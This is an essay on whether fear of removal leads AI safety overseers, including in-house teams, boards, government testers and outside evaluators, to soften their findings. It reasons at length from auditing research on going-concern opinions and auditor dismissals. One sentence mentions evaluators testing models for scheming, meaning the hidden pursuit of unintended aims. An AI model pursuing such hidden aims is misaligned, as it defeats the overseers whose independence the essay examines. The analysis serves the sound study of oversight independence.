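# Does the Threat of Removal Soften Safety Judgments by AI Overseers?

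## Who oversees AI safety, and who can remove them?

AI safety overseers are the people and organisations that judge whether an AI system is safe enough to build, use or release, and whether the company behind it handles the risks properly. They range from a company's own employees to government laboratories. Many overseers judge people or companies that can remove them. For example, a manager can dismiss a safety researcher who objects to a release, and a company can stop sharing its models with an outside tester whose reports embarrass it.

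That raises the question of whether overseers soften bad news to keep their positions. AI oversight is new and offers little data on this, and much of it is not public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that outsiders can rarely tell from what AI companies publish whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Company auditing has a longer record, as researchers have studied for over forty years how auditors behave when a client that can dismiss them looks likely to fail.

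### Four kinds of overseer

In-house safety staff at AI companies test models before release, study how the models go wrong and advise the executives who decide whether to release them. They know the systems well, but they depend on the company for their salary and often for shares in it. Some companies also have an internal audit team that is partly independent of the people who build the products. Brundage and colleagues consider such a team too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance on its own.

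Directors and trustees are an unusual case because, on paper, they have power over the managers. A board of directors hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. At some AI companies, another body sits above the board or chooses some of its members. OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation with its own board, and Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But directors and trustees are appointed too, and whoever has the power to appoint them can often remove them or let their terms expire.

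Government testers include the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), companies allow the two institutes to test models before release but have no obligation to listen to them. An AI company cannot dismiss a civil servant, but it may be able to end the testers' role by withholding its next model. Their own government can also end it by replacing them or cutting their budget.

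Outside evaluators are private organisations that test models or review a developer's safety work, and their funding varies considerably. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on course to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations, including from AISI, and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a large amount of free model access. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, meaning the hidden pursuit of aims that nobody intended. By contrast with METR, it generally asks for a market fee, but it refuses any fee that depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo Research (2026) has since announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, with outside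 investors and a separate team that builds safety products.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed in November 2026 to a six-week embedded assessment pilot at OpenAI, in which evaluators work inside the company. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the laboratory accepts no payment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access the evaluators request.

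An evaluator who declines payment still depends on the developer for access to the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers payment to all its outside assessors and that some decline it. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because their developers cannot withdraw access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of such models, from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which METR carried out with no company involvement.

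Arrangements vary from company to company, but the usual ones look like this:

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove, and by what route |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety staff | Company managers | The company | Managers: dismissal, reassignment, closing the team |
| Directors and trustees | Shareholders, fellow board members, or a controlling foundation or trust | The company, foundation or trust | Usually whoever appoints: a vote, or no new term |
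| Government testers | Ministers or agency heads | Taxpayers | The government: dismissal, reassignment, budget cuts. The company: no access to unreleased models |
| Outside evaluators | The AI company, by invitation or contract | Donors, investors or the AI company | The company: ending or not renewing the contract, no further access. Funders: no further money |

Removal covers every route in the last column, including those that attract little attention. A company that forces out a director will probably have to explain the decision to someone, but it may not have to explain why it didn't invite an evaluator back to test its next model. Brundage and colleagues note that the public sometimes never learns who the evaluator was, so it may not learn that the evaluator has gone.

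### Adverse judgments, retaliation and chilling

An adverse judgment is a finding, whether right or wrong, that the overseen party does not want. Suppose a safety team tests a new model, finds that it gives usable help with building a biological weapon despite its safeguards, and advises the company not to release it. That advice is an adverse judgment if the company was hoping to release the model. An example from auditing is a going-concern opinion, in which the auditor states substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, usually over the next year.

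Retaliation is removal, or another penalty, that the overseen party imposes because of an adverse judgment. Penalties other than removal also matter. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies. Their demands include funding that evaluators can count on even after reaching unflattering conclusions, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. They want the same protection for an evaluator's choice of reasonable methods and for the evaluator's findings. That seems right, since a company that expects a bad result has reason to act before the evaluator writes it down.

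The "because" in the definition is hard to prove. Companies often part with staff and advisers for ordinary reasons, such as the end of a project, a budget cut or a cheaper replacement, so a dismissal that follows a warning is not enough to show retaliation.

Chilling is a change in what an overseer says that is caused by fear of removal rather than by the evidence. The overseer might soften a phrase, omit a finding or decide not to run a test. This can happen without lying, and the overseer may not even notice it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by Meredith Whittaker to describe how people who depend on industry for computing power and models feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even though no one censors them. Brundage and colleagues note that even when a contract guarantees payment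 whatever the result, the evaluator may suspect that the next contract depends on a favorable report.

Retaliation and chilling can each occur without the other. Suppose safety teams at two companies get the same alarming test results. The first team advises against release, and its managers dismiss it for doing so. That is retaliation, but the team wasn't chilled, because it said what the evidence supported. The second team, having seen the dismissal, writes that the model "would benefit from further monitoring", and its members keep their jobs. That team was chilled, although nobody retaliated against it.

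A count of dismissals is a poor measure of fear. The second company looks better to an outsider because it has no dismissals and no alarming reports. But if fear deterred every overseer from delivering an adverse judgment, companies would have nothing to punish. A company that tolerates bad news would also have no dismissals, so a clean record alone is weak evidence of whether overseers are afraid.

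Chilling also differs from editing by the company. OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. If a company used such a right to delete a finding, readers wouldn't see it, but the overseer would still have made the judgment and told the company.

### What auditors do, and who hires them

A company's managers prepare financial statements, which show what the company owns, owes and earns. In an audit, an outside accounting firm examines the records behind those statements and reports whether the statements give a fair picture under the accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on that report because they cannot examine the records themselves.

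The company under audit hires and pays the auditor. At companies listed on American stock exchanges, the audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, generally makes the choice, so that the executive whose numbers the auditor checks cannot also dismiss the auditor.

Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that they will stay in business as a "going concern". This affects how they value their assets. A half-finished production line is worth something to a business that will complete it, but may be worth only its scrap value to one that has to sell its assets next month. *AS 2415*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that regulates the auditors of American listed companies, requires the auditor to evaluate whether there is substantial doubt about the company's ability to continue.

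The auditor starts with what the ordinary audit work has found, such as repeated losses, a loan default or the loss of a main customer. If these signs raise substantial doubt, the auditor asks what the managers plan to do, such as selling assets, borrowing, cutting spending or raising new capital, and assesses how likely the plans are to work. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor adds a paragraph to the audit report. The auditor's assessment covers at most one year from the date of the statements. Managers must make their own assessment, which covers the year after the company issues the statements, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities* (2020). Their period ends a little later because companies issue statements some time after the date on them.

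The PCAOB requires the paragraph to include the terms "substantial doubt" and "going concern", and it prohibits conditional wording, such as saying that there may be doubt if the losses continue. Because this leaves little room to soften the paragraph, an auditor who wants to spare the client has to leave it out.

A going-concern paragraph is an adverse judgment in the sense that it is news the company does not want. It is different from an "adverse opinion", which is an auditor's finding that the accounts do not give a fair picture. A going-concern paragraph usually accompanies accounts that the auditor accepts.

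Researchers call any change of audit firm an auditor switch, whether the company dismissed the auditor or the auditor resigned. A company may dismiss its auditor in retaliation, but an auditor who resigns because the client has become too risky to be worth the fee has not been punished. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a firm that expects to be dismissed may resign first. Still, anyone who counts every switch after a going-concern opinion as a penalty will include some auditors who chose to leave.

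Opinion shopping is choosing or changing an auditor to get a more favourable opinion. A company that dismisses its auditor out of anger, without considering what the successor will write, is retaliating rather than shopping. A company that changes auditors in the hope of a better opinion is still shopping, even if the new auditor turns out to be as worried as the old one. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI companies could shop for favourable evaluators in the same way, because each developer negotiates its own confidential contracts. They recommend standard terms as a partial remedy.

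### Why auditing is the comparison

Auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. Evaluators like Apollo Research, which charges the developers it tests, are in the same position. METR and Transluce are partly in that position because they charge no fee but need access from developers. Many other professions have the same conflict, but auditing is unusual because researchers can measure the effect.

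A going-concern opinion is a yes-or-no statement, and for listed companies it is public, so a researcher can collect thousands of audit reports and note which ones contain it. AI safety has no comparable record. A typical evaluation report is long and full of qualifications, so one softened sentence is very hard to detect. Brundage and colleagues also observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

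Researchers can also check auditors' judgments against later events, by looking for auditors who stayed silent about a company that went bankrupt within the year or raised doubts about one that survived. If auditors with more to lose stay silent more often about otherwise similar companies that fail, that is a reason to suspect chilling. The check is rough. The PCAOB itself says that a failure soon after a report that raised no such doubts does not, in itself, show inadequate work, since auditors are not responsible for predicting the future. An auditor's doubts can also help cause a bankruptcy, if lenders read them and pull out. The method is therefore more useful for studying large numbers of audits than for judging any single one. Even this rough check is mostly unavailable for AI, because when a company follows advice not to release a model, nobody finds out what the release would have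 done.

The comparison with audit firms fits outside evaluators best. Safety employees and directors hold their positions on different terms, so findings about audit firms apply less directly to them. Evaluators also differ from auditors, in at least two ways that suggest the pressure in AI could be stronger. First, audit firms can spread their income over many clients, but an evaluator has few frontier AI developers to work for. Brundage and colleagues mention 10% or 15% of annual fees as typical benchmarks for how much revenue from one client threatens independence, and an evaluator may find it hard to stay below that. Second, the law requires listed companies to have an audit, so a company that dismisses its auditor has to find another, who may reach the same conclusion, but an AI company that drops an evaluator can often do without a replacement.

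## How can a threat that is seldom carried out change a judgment?

An overseer who expects to be punished for reporting bad news can avoid the punishment by not reporting it. How much the threat of removal sways overseers depends on what they have to lose, which for an auditor is mainly future income from the client.

### What an auditor loses with a client

The standard account comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*. It assumes that the first audit of a client costs more than later ones, because the audit firm has to learn how the client's business works and where errors are likely to arise. As Simunic and Stein (1986) explain the argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, firms competing for a new client anticipate the later savings and bid less than the first audit will cost them, a practice accountants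 call low-balling. The winner recovers its loss later through fees that exceed the cost of the work.

Suppose a first audit costs a firm $160,000, each later one costs $100,000, and the firm expects to keep the client for six years. Ignoring interest, the six audits cost $660,000, so competition pushes the fee down to $110,000 a year. The firm loses $50,000 in the first year and then earns $10,000 above cost in each of the next five. A rival can't profitably undercut the firm, because the rival's first audit would also cost $160,000.

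The surplus still to come is the firm's quasi-rent, the future benefit it would lose if removed. It is called "quasi" because the firm earns no more than a normal return over the full six years. But if the firm loses the client after one year, it has lost $50,000. The client knows this, which gives it bargaining power when the two disagree about the accounts. Banning cheap first bids would not remove this power, because the incumbent would still have lower costs than newcomers in later years.

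DeAngelo's argument also gives auditors a reason not to cover up for a client, because they could lose their other clients if the truth comes out. A firm with 100 such clients would risk about $5 million in quasi-rents to protect $50,000, while a firm with two would risk $50,000 to protect the same amount. Larger firms should therefore be more independent, a conclusion DeAngelo developed in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats fee income spread over many clients as the key private incentive for good audits.

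A firm's size can mislead, though, because the people who make the judgment may work in one small part of it. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, measured clients by their sales, as a stand-in for fees. At each of the five biggest American audit firms, the largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the sales that the firm audited nationally. In the local offices that sign the reports, the average client accounted for around 8% of the office's total. An office that lost a large client could lose some of its staff, and its partners could earn less.

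Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown empirically that auditing had a significant learning curve. Later evidence supports the assumption at least in part. In *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, Cheynel and Zhou (2024) estimated a model of competition between audit firms and found that a longer relationship lowers the cost of an audit. It also lowers the fee, so the client gets some of the saving and the quasi-rent is smaller than the cost advantage alone would suggest. Low-balling and impaired independence may not require a learning curve, however. *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence* presents a model in which both arise because the incumbent and the client know more than outsiders about how the cost and quality of future audits will vary.

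### A rule for when to speak

A simple rule captures the overseer's choice between giving an adverse judgment and staying silent. It needs five quantities:

- p is the probability, in the overseer's own estimate, that the company will fail.
- L is the loss to the overseer from having stayed silent before a failure, for example through lawsuits or a damaged reputation.
- F is the cost to the overseer of a false alarm, apart from removal.
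- R is the quasi-rent.
- d is the added risk of removal: the probability of removal after an adverse judgment minus the probability after a favourable one.

Staying silent costs the overseer p × L on average. Speaking costs d × R whether or not the company fails, plus F if it survives, which has probability 1 − p. An overseer who cares only about these costs will speak if pL is greater than dR + (1 − p)F. Rearranging gives a threshold:

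**p > (dR + F) / (L + F)**

Suppose L = 10 and F = 1, in any unit of money. If the overseer has nothing to lose from removal, R is 0 and the threshold is 1/11, so the overseer warns of any company with more than about a 9% chance of failure. If instead R = 4 and d = 0.5, an adverse judgment adds a 50% chance of losing something worth 4, and the threshold rises to 3/11, or about 27%. The overseer now stays silent about companies with a 9% to 27% chance of failure, although the evidence about them is the same. If dR were as large as L, the overseer would have no reason to warn even when certain of failure.

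The rule slightly overstates the effect on auditors, because a bankrupt client pays no more fees. An auditor who expects to lose the client if it fails should count dR only in the case where the client survives, which lowers the threshold from 27% to 23%. For an AI evaluator, "failure" would mean something like serious harm from a released model. The simpler rule fits better here, because the developer might well survive that and go on granting or refusing access, which can make up most of R for an unpaid evaluator.

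Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (1997), in *Strategic Auditor Behavior and Going‐Concern Decisions*, analysed a fuller game in which the client also makes choices. In their model, auditors are less willing to give a going-concern opinion when the threat of dismissal is more credible, and when the opinion itself is more likely to bring the company down, for instance by scaring off lenders. Under the rule, the risk of the company's collapse adds to the cost of speaking.

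Matsumura and colleagues also found that auditors give fewer going-concern opinions when their forecasts are noisier. The rule may explain why. If about 5% of similar companies fail, weak evidence will seldom raise a sensible estimate from 5% to above 27%, though strong evidence might. So a threat of removal should matter more where tests are unreliable. This is worrying for AI safety, where evaluators often have to judge harms that have not yet occurred.

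### Why an effective threat leaves few dismissals

In this example, 100 auditors each have one shaky client. Sixty clients have a 5% chance of failing, thirty have a 20% chance and ten have a 40% chance. As before, L = 10, F = 1 and R = 4, and companies are assumed to dismiss auditors only after adverse opinions. The table shows the expected results as the threat grows.

| Added risk of removal (d) | Threshold for speaking | Adverse opinions | Dismissals | Failures without a warning |
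|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 42% | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Dismissals rise from zero and then fall back to zero, so the top and bottom rows have the same number, even though auditors speak freely in one and not at all in the other. Going from d = 0.1 to d = 0.5 adds only one dismissal but prevents 30 warnings. The last column does distinguish a tolerant company from a feared one, which is why researchers compare audit opinions with later bankruptcies.

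Dividing dismissals by adverse opinions can also understate the threat. Suppose half of the 100 companies never dismiss auditors for adverse opinions, the other half nearly always do, and the auditors know which is which. Both halves have the same mix of risks, but auditors give 20 adverse opinions at the tolerant companies and none at the harsh ones. A researcher would find 20 adverse opinions and no dismissals, and might conclude that auditors have nothing to fear, even though only auditors at the tolerant companies gave adverse opinions.

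The overseer weighs the perceived risk of removal, so d can be high even without recent dismissals. One well-known case from years ago or a remark by an executive might be enough. A mistaken belief about the risk can also persist, because nobody tests it by giving bad news.

Researchers can instead estimate a threat's effect by comparing how people behave when the threat is stronger or weaker. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, propose to do this for the audit regulator's inspections. Their model separates the work auditors do because of the current inspection risk from the work they do to avoid a bad record, which would bring stricter monitoring later. Counting sanctions would miss most of this effort, since auditors who work harder to avoid a sanction don't receive one. A similar study of dismissal would compare auditors who have more to lose with auditors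 who have less, at companies in similar trouble.

### When switching pays for the company

A threat works only if the overseer believes the company would carry it out, and the expense of dismissing an auditor makes that harder to believe. Siew Hong Teoh (1992), in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, analysed the decision from the company's side. The company gains from switching only if it expects the successor, who will examine the same accounts, to reach a milder conclusion.

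Suppose a clean opinion is worth $10 million to a company, and switching auditors costs it $2 million in fees, disruption and suspicion. The current auditor has a 90% chance of repeating last year's going-concern opinion. If a new auditor would have an 80% chance of issuing one, switching raises the chance of a clean opinion from 10% to 20%. That gain is worth $1 million, which is less than the switch costs. If the new auditor's chance is 50%, the gain is worth $4 million and switching is worthwhile. Matsumura and colleagues also found in their game that clients are more willing to switch when auditors are more likely to disagree.

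The suspicion is part of the cost because, in Teoh's analysis, investors draw conclusions from whether a company switches auditors or keeps the one it has. A company that drops its auditor after a bad opinion may seem to be avoiding an accurate judgment. One that keeps the auditor may be confident of recovering, or may expect every other firm to agree with the opinion. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019) similarly finds that investors learn from either choice, using a model in which the current auditor bids against outsiders who know less about the company.

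A company can also end up with a milder auditor without looking for one. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* models an incumbent auditor who knows when a client is complex or risky to audit and an outside bidder who doesn't. The outsider bids too low and wins the clients that the incumbent would have charged more. Because these clients are harder to audit, the new auditor is more likely to approve a favourable report by mistake. The companies that switch therefore pay less and get more favourable reports on average, without anyone pressing for a better opinion.

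In Teoh's account, much of the restraint on a company comes from its need for a successor and from investors noticing the switch. An AI developer that drops an evaluator may not need to replace it, and investors may not notice, so a threat of removal is easier to believe.

### Silence, softer wording and mild appointments

The decision rule describes an overseer who keeps quiet, but fear of removal can also make the overseer less likely to discover a problem. DeAngelo, in her paper on auditor size, defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. If an overseer would speak only above 42%, and a test that takes substantial resources could raise the estimate to 30% at most, the overseer has little reason to run the test.

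An overseer that writes in free prose, as AI evaluators do, can also soften its wording. Suppose a clear warning carries the same losses as before, with R = 4 and d = 0.5. A vague warning adds only 0.1 to the risk of removal, has a false-alarm loss of 0.2, and reduces the loss after a failure from 10 to 4, because the overseer can point to the passage and claim to have raised the issue. To minimize its expected loss, the overseer stays silent when the probability of failure is below about 10%, writes the vague warning between 10% and 50%, and gives the clear one only above 50%. Without the vague option, it would give clear warnings above 27%. A reader therefore loses some clear warnings and gains a larger number of vague ones.

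Some of that vagueness would occur even if the overseer lost nothing by being removed. With R = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, clear warnings begin at 17%, and the threat raises that threshold to 50%. The PCAOB bans conditional language in going-concern paragraphs, which rules out most vague warnings by auditors. The ban should produce more clear warnings in some cases and more silence in others.

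A company can get the same mild reports without any threat by appointing only overseers who are already mild. Competent people can read the same evidence and disagree about p, and they can differ in how much they mind a false alarm. A company that has seen their earlier work can pick the one who worries least. That overseer honestly reports what the evidence suggests to them, so this isn't chilling, and job security doesn't help. Protecting a mild overseer from dismissal may make things worse by keeping out a stricter one.

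### Where each protection acts

Requiring companies to explain dismissals publicly lowers d, because a company then has more to lose by removing an auditor and should do it less often. Giving the decision to someone outside management, such as an independent audit committee, also lowers d if they don't share management's dislike of the finding. Mandatory rotation lowers R, since an auditor who has to leave on a fixed date has less future income to protect. The rule depends on d and R only through their product, so halving either one lowers the threshold from 27% to 18% with the earlier numbers.

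Liability and reputation raise L. Doubling L from 10 to 20 lowers the threshold to 14%, a larger reduction than halving d or R would give. But it would also lower the threshold of an overseer under no threat, from 9% to 5%. Heavier liability makes overseers speak up more often, even about companies that are probably fine, whereas removing the threat only undoes its effect on their judgment.

For auditors, L has at times been very large. *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997) reports that judgments, settlements and legal defence cost the six biggest American firms $367 million in 1990 and $1.08 billion in 1993. The 1993 total was 19% of that year's accounting and auditing revenue, or about 12% after insurance. Not all of this counts toward L, because lawsuits also follow errors at companies that stay in business. Each year from 1990 to 1993, between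 34% and 58% of the claims involved insolvent clients.

Antle and colleagues concluded that liability gives auditors real incentives to stay independent. They wrote for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which was then arguing for looser independence rules, but the sums are large enough to take seriously. Reynolds and Francis add that the risk grows with the client's size. A lawsuit over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors, for example, would have exceeded any big audit firm's annual global revenue. A large client can therefore raise both R and L, so we can't tell from theory alone whether its auditor will be more or less lenient.

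None of these measures does much to stop a company from appointing a lenient overseer. To prevent that, someone other than the company has to choose the overseer, or the company has to accept a choice made before it knows which candidates will be lenient.

### Conscience, reputation and self-deception

The rule assumes an overseer who weighs only money and career, but many care about other things too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* quotes the American auditors' code of ethics, under which members are to serve the public interest and never subordinate their judgment to others. The rule can account for conscience as an added loss from hiding a justified warning. If hiding one would trouble an overseer as much as losing 2 units of money, that exactly offsets the dR of 2 in the example, and the threshold returns to 9%. A threat may therefore have a large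 effect on one person but none on a colleague in the same job.

Auditors can also earn more by being tough. Simunic and Stein describe earlier work by Dopuch and Simunic, who argued that honest managers want a credible auditor because investors will then believe their accounts. On that view, an audit firm known for reporting problems can charge more for a favorable report. The evidence available to Simunic and Stein was mixed. One study of 397 American audits found no price premium for the biggest firms, while another, of 136 Australian companies, found one.

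More recently, *Don't make me look bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2019) suggests that auditors can lose fees by gaining a reputation for bad news. It examined auditors who report material weaknesses in a client's internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. The study used 13 years of data on 885 local offices, according to Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*. In the year after an office reported such a weakness, its average fees grew by about 8 percent less than they otherwise would have, on top of the fees it lost when the criticised clients left. If that estimate is right, d and R understate the cost of speaking, because they cover only the client that received the bad news.

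The audit firm may also penalize the partner who signs the opinion, as Bakke and Rowe (2026) discuss in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*. An earlier version of the research, which Thomson Reuters covered in *Study finds negative impact on audit partners*, found that partners fared worst when the opinion was more subjective and the client more important. A partner could therefore have reason to keep quiet even if the client would never dismiss the firm.

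The rule's most serious omission concerns p, which it treats as the overseer's honest reading of the evidence. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which affiliation with an interested party shifted people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. An auditor might look at evidence that warrants an estimate of 30%, honestly estimate 20%, and leave out the warning. A confidential survey would not uncover the problem, because the auditor would answer 20% there too.

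## Do companies dismiss auditors who doubt their survival?

Most researchers who have looked at the question since the early 1980s have found that companies change auditors more often after a bad opinion. The size of the increase estimates d, the added risk of removal, only if the researchers compare the right companies. A company in financial trouble has several reasons to change auditors, and some are unrelated to the auditor's opinion.

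### Switching after a bad opinion

Auditor switches are fairly rare. *How Independent Are the Independent Auditors* examined 600 American companies between 1971 and 1973 and counted 23 switches, mostly by growing companies that left small audit firms. More recently, about 5% of companies have changed auditors each year, according to Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*.

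The early studies looked at qualified opinions, in which the auditor accepts the accounts apart from a stated reservation. That reservation could be doubt about the company's survival, but it could also be something else. Chow and Rice (1982) took a random sample of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and found that they switched auditors more often after qualified opinions. *A note on audit qualifications and switches* (1992) reports the same pattern in Hong Kong between 1981 and 1988. In Malaysia, however, *Incidence of Qualified Opinions* (1993) found no relationship between qualified opinions and switching. Many of the Malaysian reservations were mild, which may explain this, since a company gains little by dismissing an auditor over a mild reservation.

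Later research focused on going-concern opinions. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, cite Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (1998) among the studies that found companies switched auditors more often after unfavourable opinions. Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008), in *Costs Associated With Going-Concern-Modified Audit Opinions*, found the same pattern in Australia, where they studied every company that received a first going-concern opinion between 1994 and 1997.

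### Comparing companies in similar trouble

Suppose 15% of distressed companies and 5% of healthy ones change auditors in a given year, whatever their auditors write. Auditors give going-concern opinions almost entirely to distressed companies. A researcher who compared companies that received the opinion with all other companies would find that the first group switched auditors about three times as often, even though the opinion had no effect. The right comparison is with equally distressed companies that received clean opinions.

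Carey and his coauthors matched each company that received a going-concern opinion with a distressed company that received a clean one. The companies with going-concern opinions were still more likely to switch auditors. Auditors who gave those opinions also lost a larger share of their fees, through clients that switched or failed. The researchers found no evidence that the opinion itself made failure more likely, which suggests that much of the extra loss came from switching.

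*Do Publicly Traded Companies Engage in Opinion Shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024) gives more recent American figures. Its sample has 3,795 annual records from 2004 to 2015, all from loss-making companies with more short-term debts than short-term assets. The company had a new auditor in 8.3% of the records. The study's averages and correlations imply that about 17% of companies that had received a going-concern opinion the year before switched auditors, compared with about 5.5% of the others.

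The gap of 11 percentage points shrinks only slightly when Desai and colleagues adjust for the company's size, debts, profits, cash flow and bankruptcy risk, and for whether its auditor is one of the four biggest firms. After these adjustments, a company with a 5.5% chance of switching would have about a 15% chance after a going-concern opinion, an increase of about 10 percentage points. By 2004 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law, had given audit committees the choice of auditor, so the pattern continued after that reform.

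Even this comparison is imperfect, because auditors know things that aren't in any database, such as how a client's talks with its bank are going. Two companies can have identical accounts but very different prospects, and the one with worse prospects is more likely to get the opinion. If bad prospects also lead companies to change auditors for other reasons, the estimate of 10 points is too high.

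Belgian data avoid part of this problem. Companies there must engage an audit firm for three years, so a threat to switch is more credible in the third year than in the first two. In *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect*, Vanstraelen (2003) found that companies were four times more likely to switch at the end of the term if the opinion came in the final year than if it came earlier. Every company in that comparison had received a going-concern opinion, so the auditors' private knowledge should matter less. But a company that received its opinion in the first year also had two years to recover, or to become less annoyed with its auditor. The fourfold difference also isn't an estimate of d, because the comparison included no companies with a clean record.

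### Other reasons to change auditors

A company that is short of cash may switch auditors to get a cheaper audit. Distressed companies with clean opinions should have the same motive, so cost cutting distorts the comparison only if the companies that receive going-concern opinions are even shorter of cash than their accounts suggest. Choi and colleagues found that companies that seemed to switch auditors to get a milder opinion paid higher fees to their new auditors, which is hard to explain as cost cutting.

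A change of management is harder to rule out. A company in crisis may replace its chief executive, and the new one may prefer an audit firm they have worked with before. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for changes of management, so these could account for some of the 10 points.

Fee disputes can also make it hard to tell whether a going-concern opinion caused a dismissal. In a draft paper, *A Case Against Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) found that auditors charge more and give more going-concern opinions at the end of their time with a client. One possible explanation is that the client became riskier, the audit took more work, and the two sides fell out over the bill, so the dispute led to the dismissal rather than the opinion.

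Aier and colleagues suggest another explanation, that auditors have more bargaining power when a client is already replacing them. In the decision rule, R has fallen to zero, so the auditor can speak freely. The coming dismissal would then cause the opinion, and a researcher would see more switching around going-concern opinions even if no company punished an auditor for one. This could also explain part of the Belgian result, because an auditor who doesn't expect a second term loses nothing by giving the opinion in the third year.

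Some of the switches may have been resignations by auditors who found the client too risky. Desai and colleagues counted all switches in their main analysis but got the same results when they counted only dismissals.

That check relies on companies to describe the departure accurately. Nwaeze (2024) explains in *Auditors' Life Cycle in Clients and Auditor Independence* that American listed companies must tell the SEC whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for reappointment or was dismissed, and whether the two sides had disagreed. These labels can still be misleading. For example, an audit firm that wants to leave can ask for a fee the client will not pay, and the client then reports a dismissal.

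Reported disagreements also do little to show why companies dismiss auditors. Nwaeze studied auditor changes from 1995 to 2022 that followed a dispute or another event that companies must report, such as an auditor's concern about the accounts. Companies reported a disagreement in 98 of 1,373 dismissals after going-concern opinions (7%), compared with 181 of 1,135 resignations (16%). The 7% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for retaliation, because a company can resent an opinion without formally disputing it, and one that did dispute it may have dismissed the auditor for another reason.

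### When the dismissals happen

Nwaeze also recorded how long the auditors had served when they left:

| Type of departure | Within 4 years | Within 6 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal after a going-concern opinion | 48% | 73% | 91% |
| Dismissal after a dispute or other reportable event | 38% | 60% | 80% |
| Resignation after a dispute or other reportable event | 41% | 65% | 85% |

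Nearly three-quarters of the dismissals after going-concern opinions came in the auditor's first six years. Nwaeze thinks this shows that auditors are most independent when they are new, because regulators and the public are watching them closely. A new auditor therefore resists pressure and sometimes loses the client. Later the scrutiny fades, the audit becomes routine, and the auditor stops challenging the client.

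The figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that auditors give most of their first going-concern opinions early in their tenure. In a sample of 3,232, 64% came within three years and 75% within five. The median first opinion comes in the third year and the median dismissal in the fourth. Most dismissals that follow these opinions would therefore come early even if an opinion in the twelfth year were just as likely to lead to dismissal as one in the third. The opinions may come early because distressed companies change auditors often, so a new auditor is more likely than an established one to have a distressed client.

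Separating these explanations requires knowing what share of the opinions given in each year of an auditor's service led to a dismissal. Nwaeze's sample cannot show this because it contains only auditors who left. The paper's statistical model has the same weakness, since it uses the length of an auditor's stay to explain how soon the auditor left.

Auditors lose more when they are dismissed early, whatever explains the timing. In the earlier low-balling example, dismissal after the first year cost the audit firm $50,000 of future surplus, but dismissal after the fourth would cost only $20,000. About half of the dismissals after going-concern opinions come within four years, when many audit firms may not yet have recovered their initial investment.

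### Do other clients avoid a strict auditor?

A strict auditor may also lose business from companies it has never criticised. Cowle and Rowe designed a study to isolate this effect and found that fees grew more slowly at audit offices that issued adverse internal-control opinions. They excluded clients that received an adverse opinion and then switched auditors, so the slower growth they measured came from other companies.

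Their 2019 working paper covers 4,996 annual records of American audit offices with at least four clients, from 2004 to 2016. After each adverse opinion, an office's client growth was 2.2 percentage points lower over the next year, and its fee growth was 6.1 points lower. According to Colorado State University, the published version puts these effects at 2.8% and 4.2%. An average office has 13 clients, so a typical client pays about 8% of its fees, and either fee estimate is more than half of that.

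The effect came mainly from the office winning fewer new clients. It was stronger when the criticised client was large and when the adverse opinion listed more problems. Client growth was only 0.8 points lower in the second year, and the effect had disappeared by the third. Cowle and Rowe also found in the published version that offices regained some of their lost growth when they gave fewer adverse opinions.

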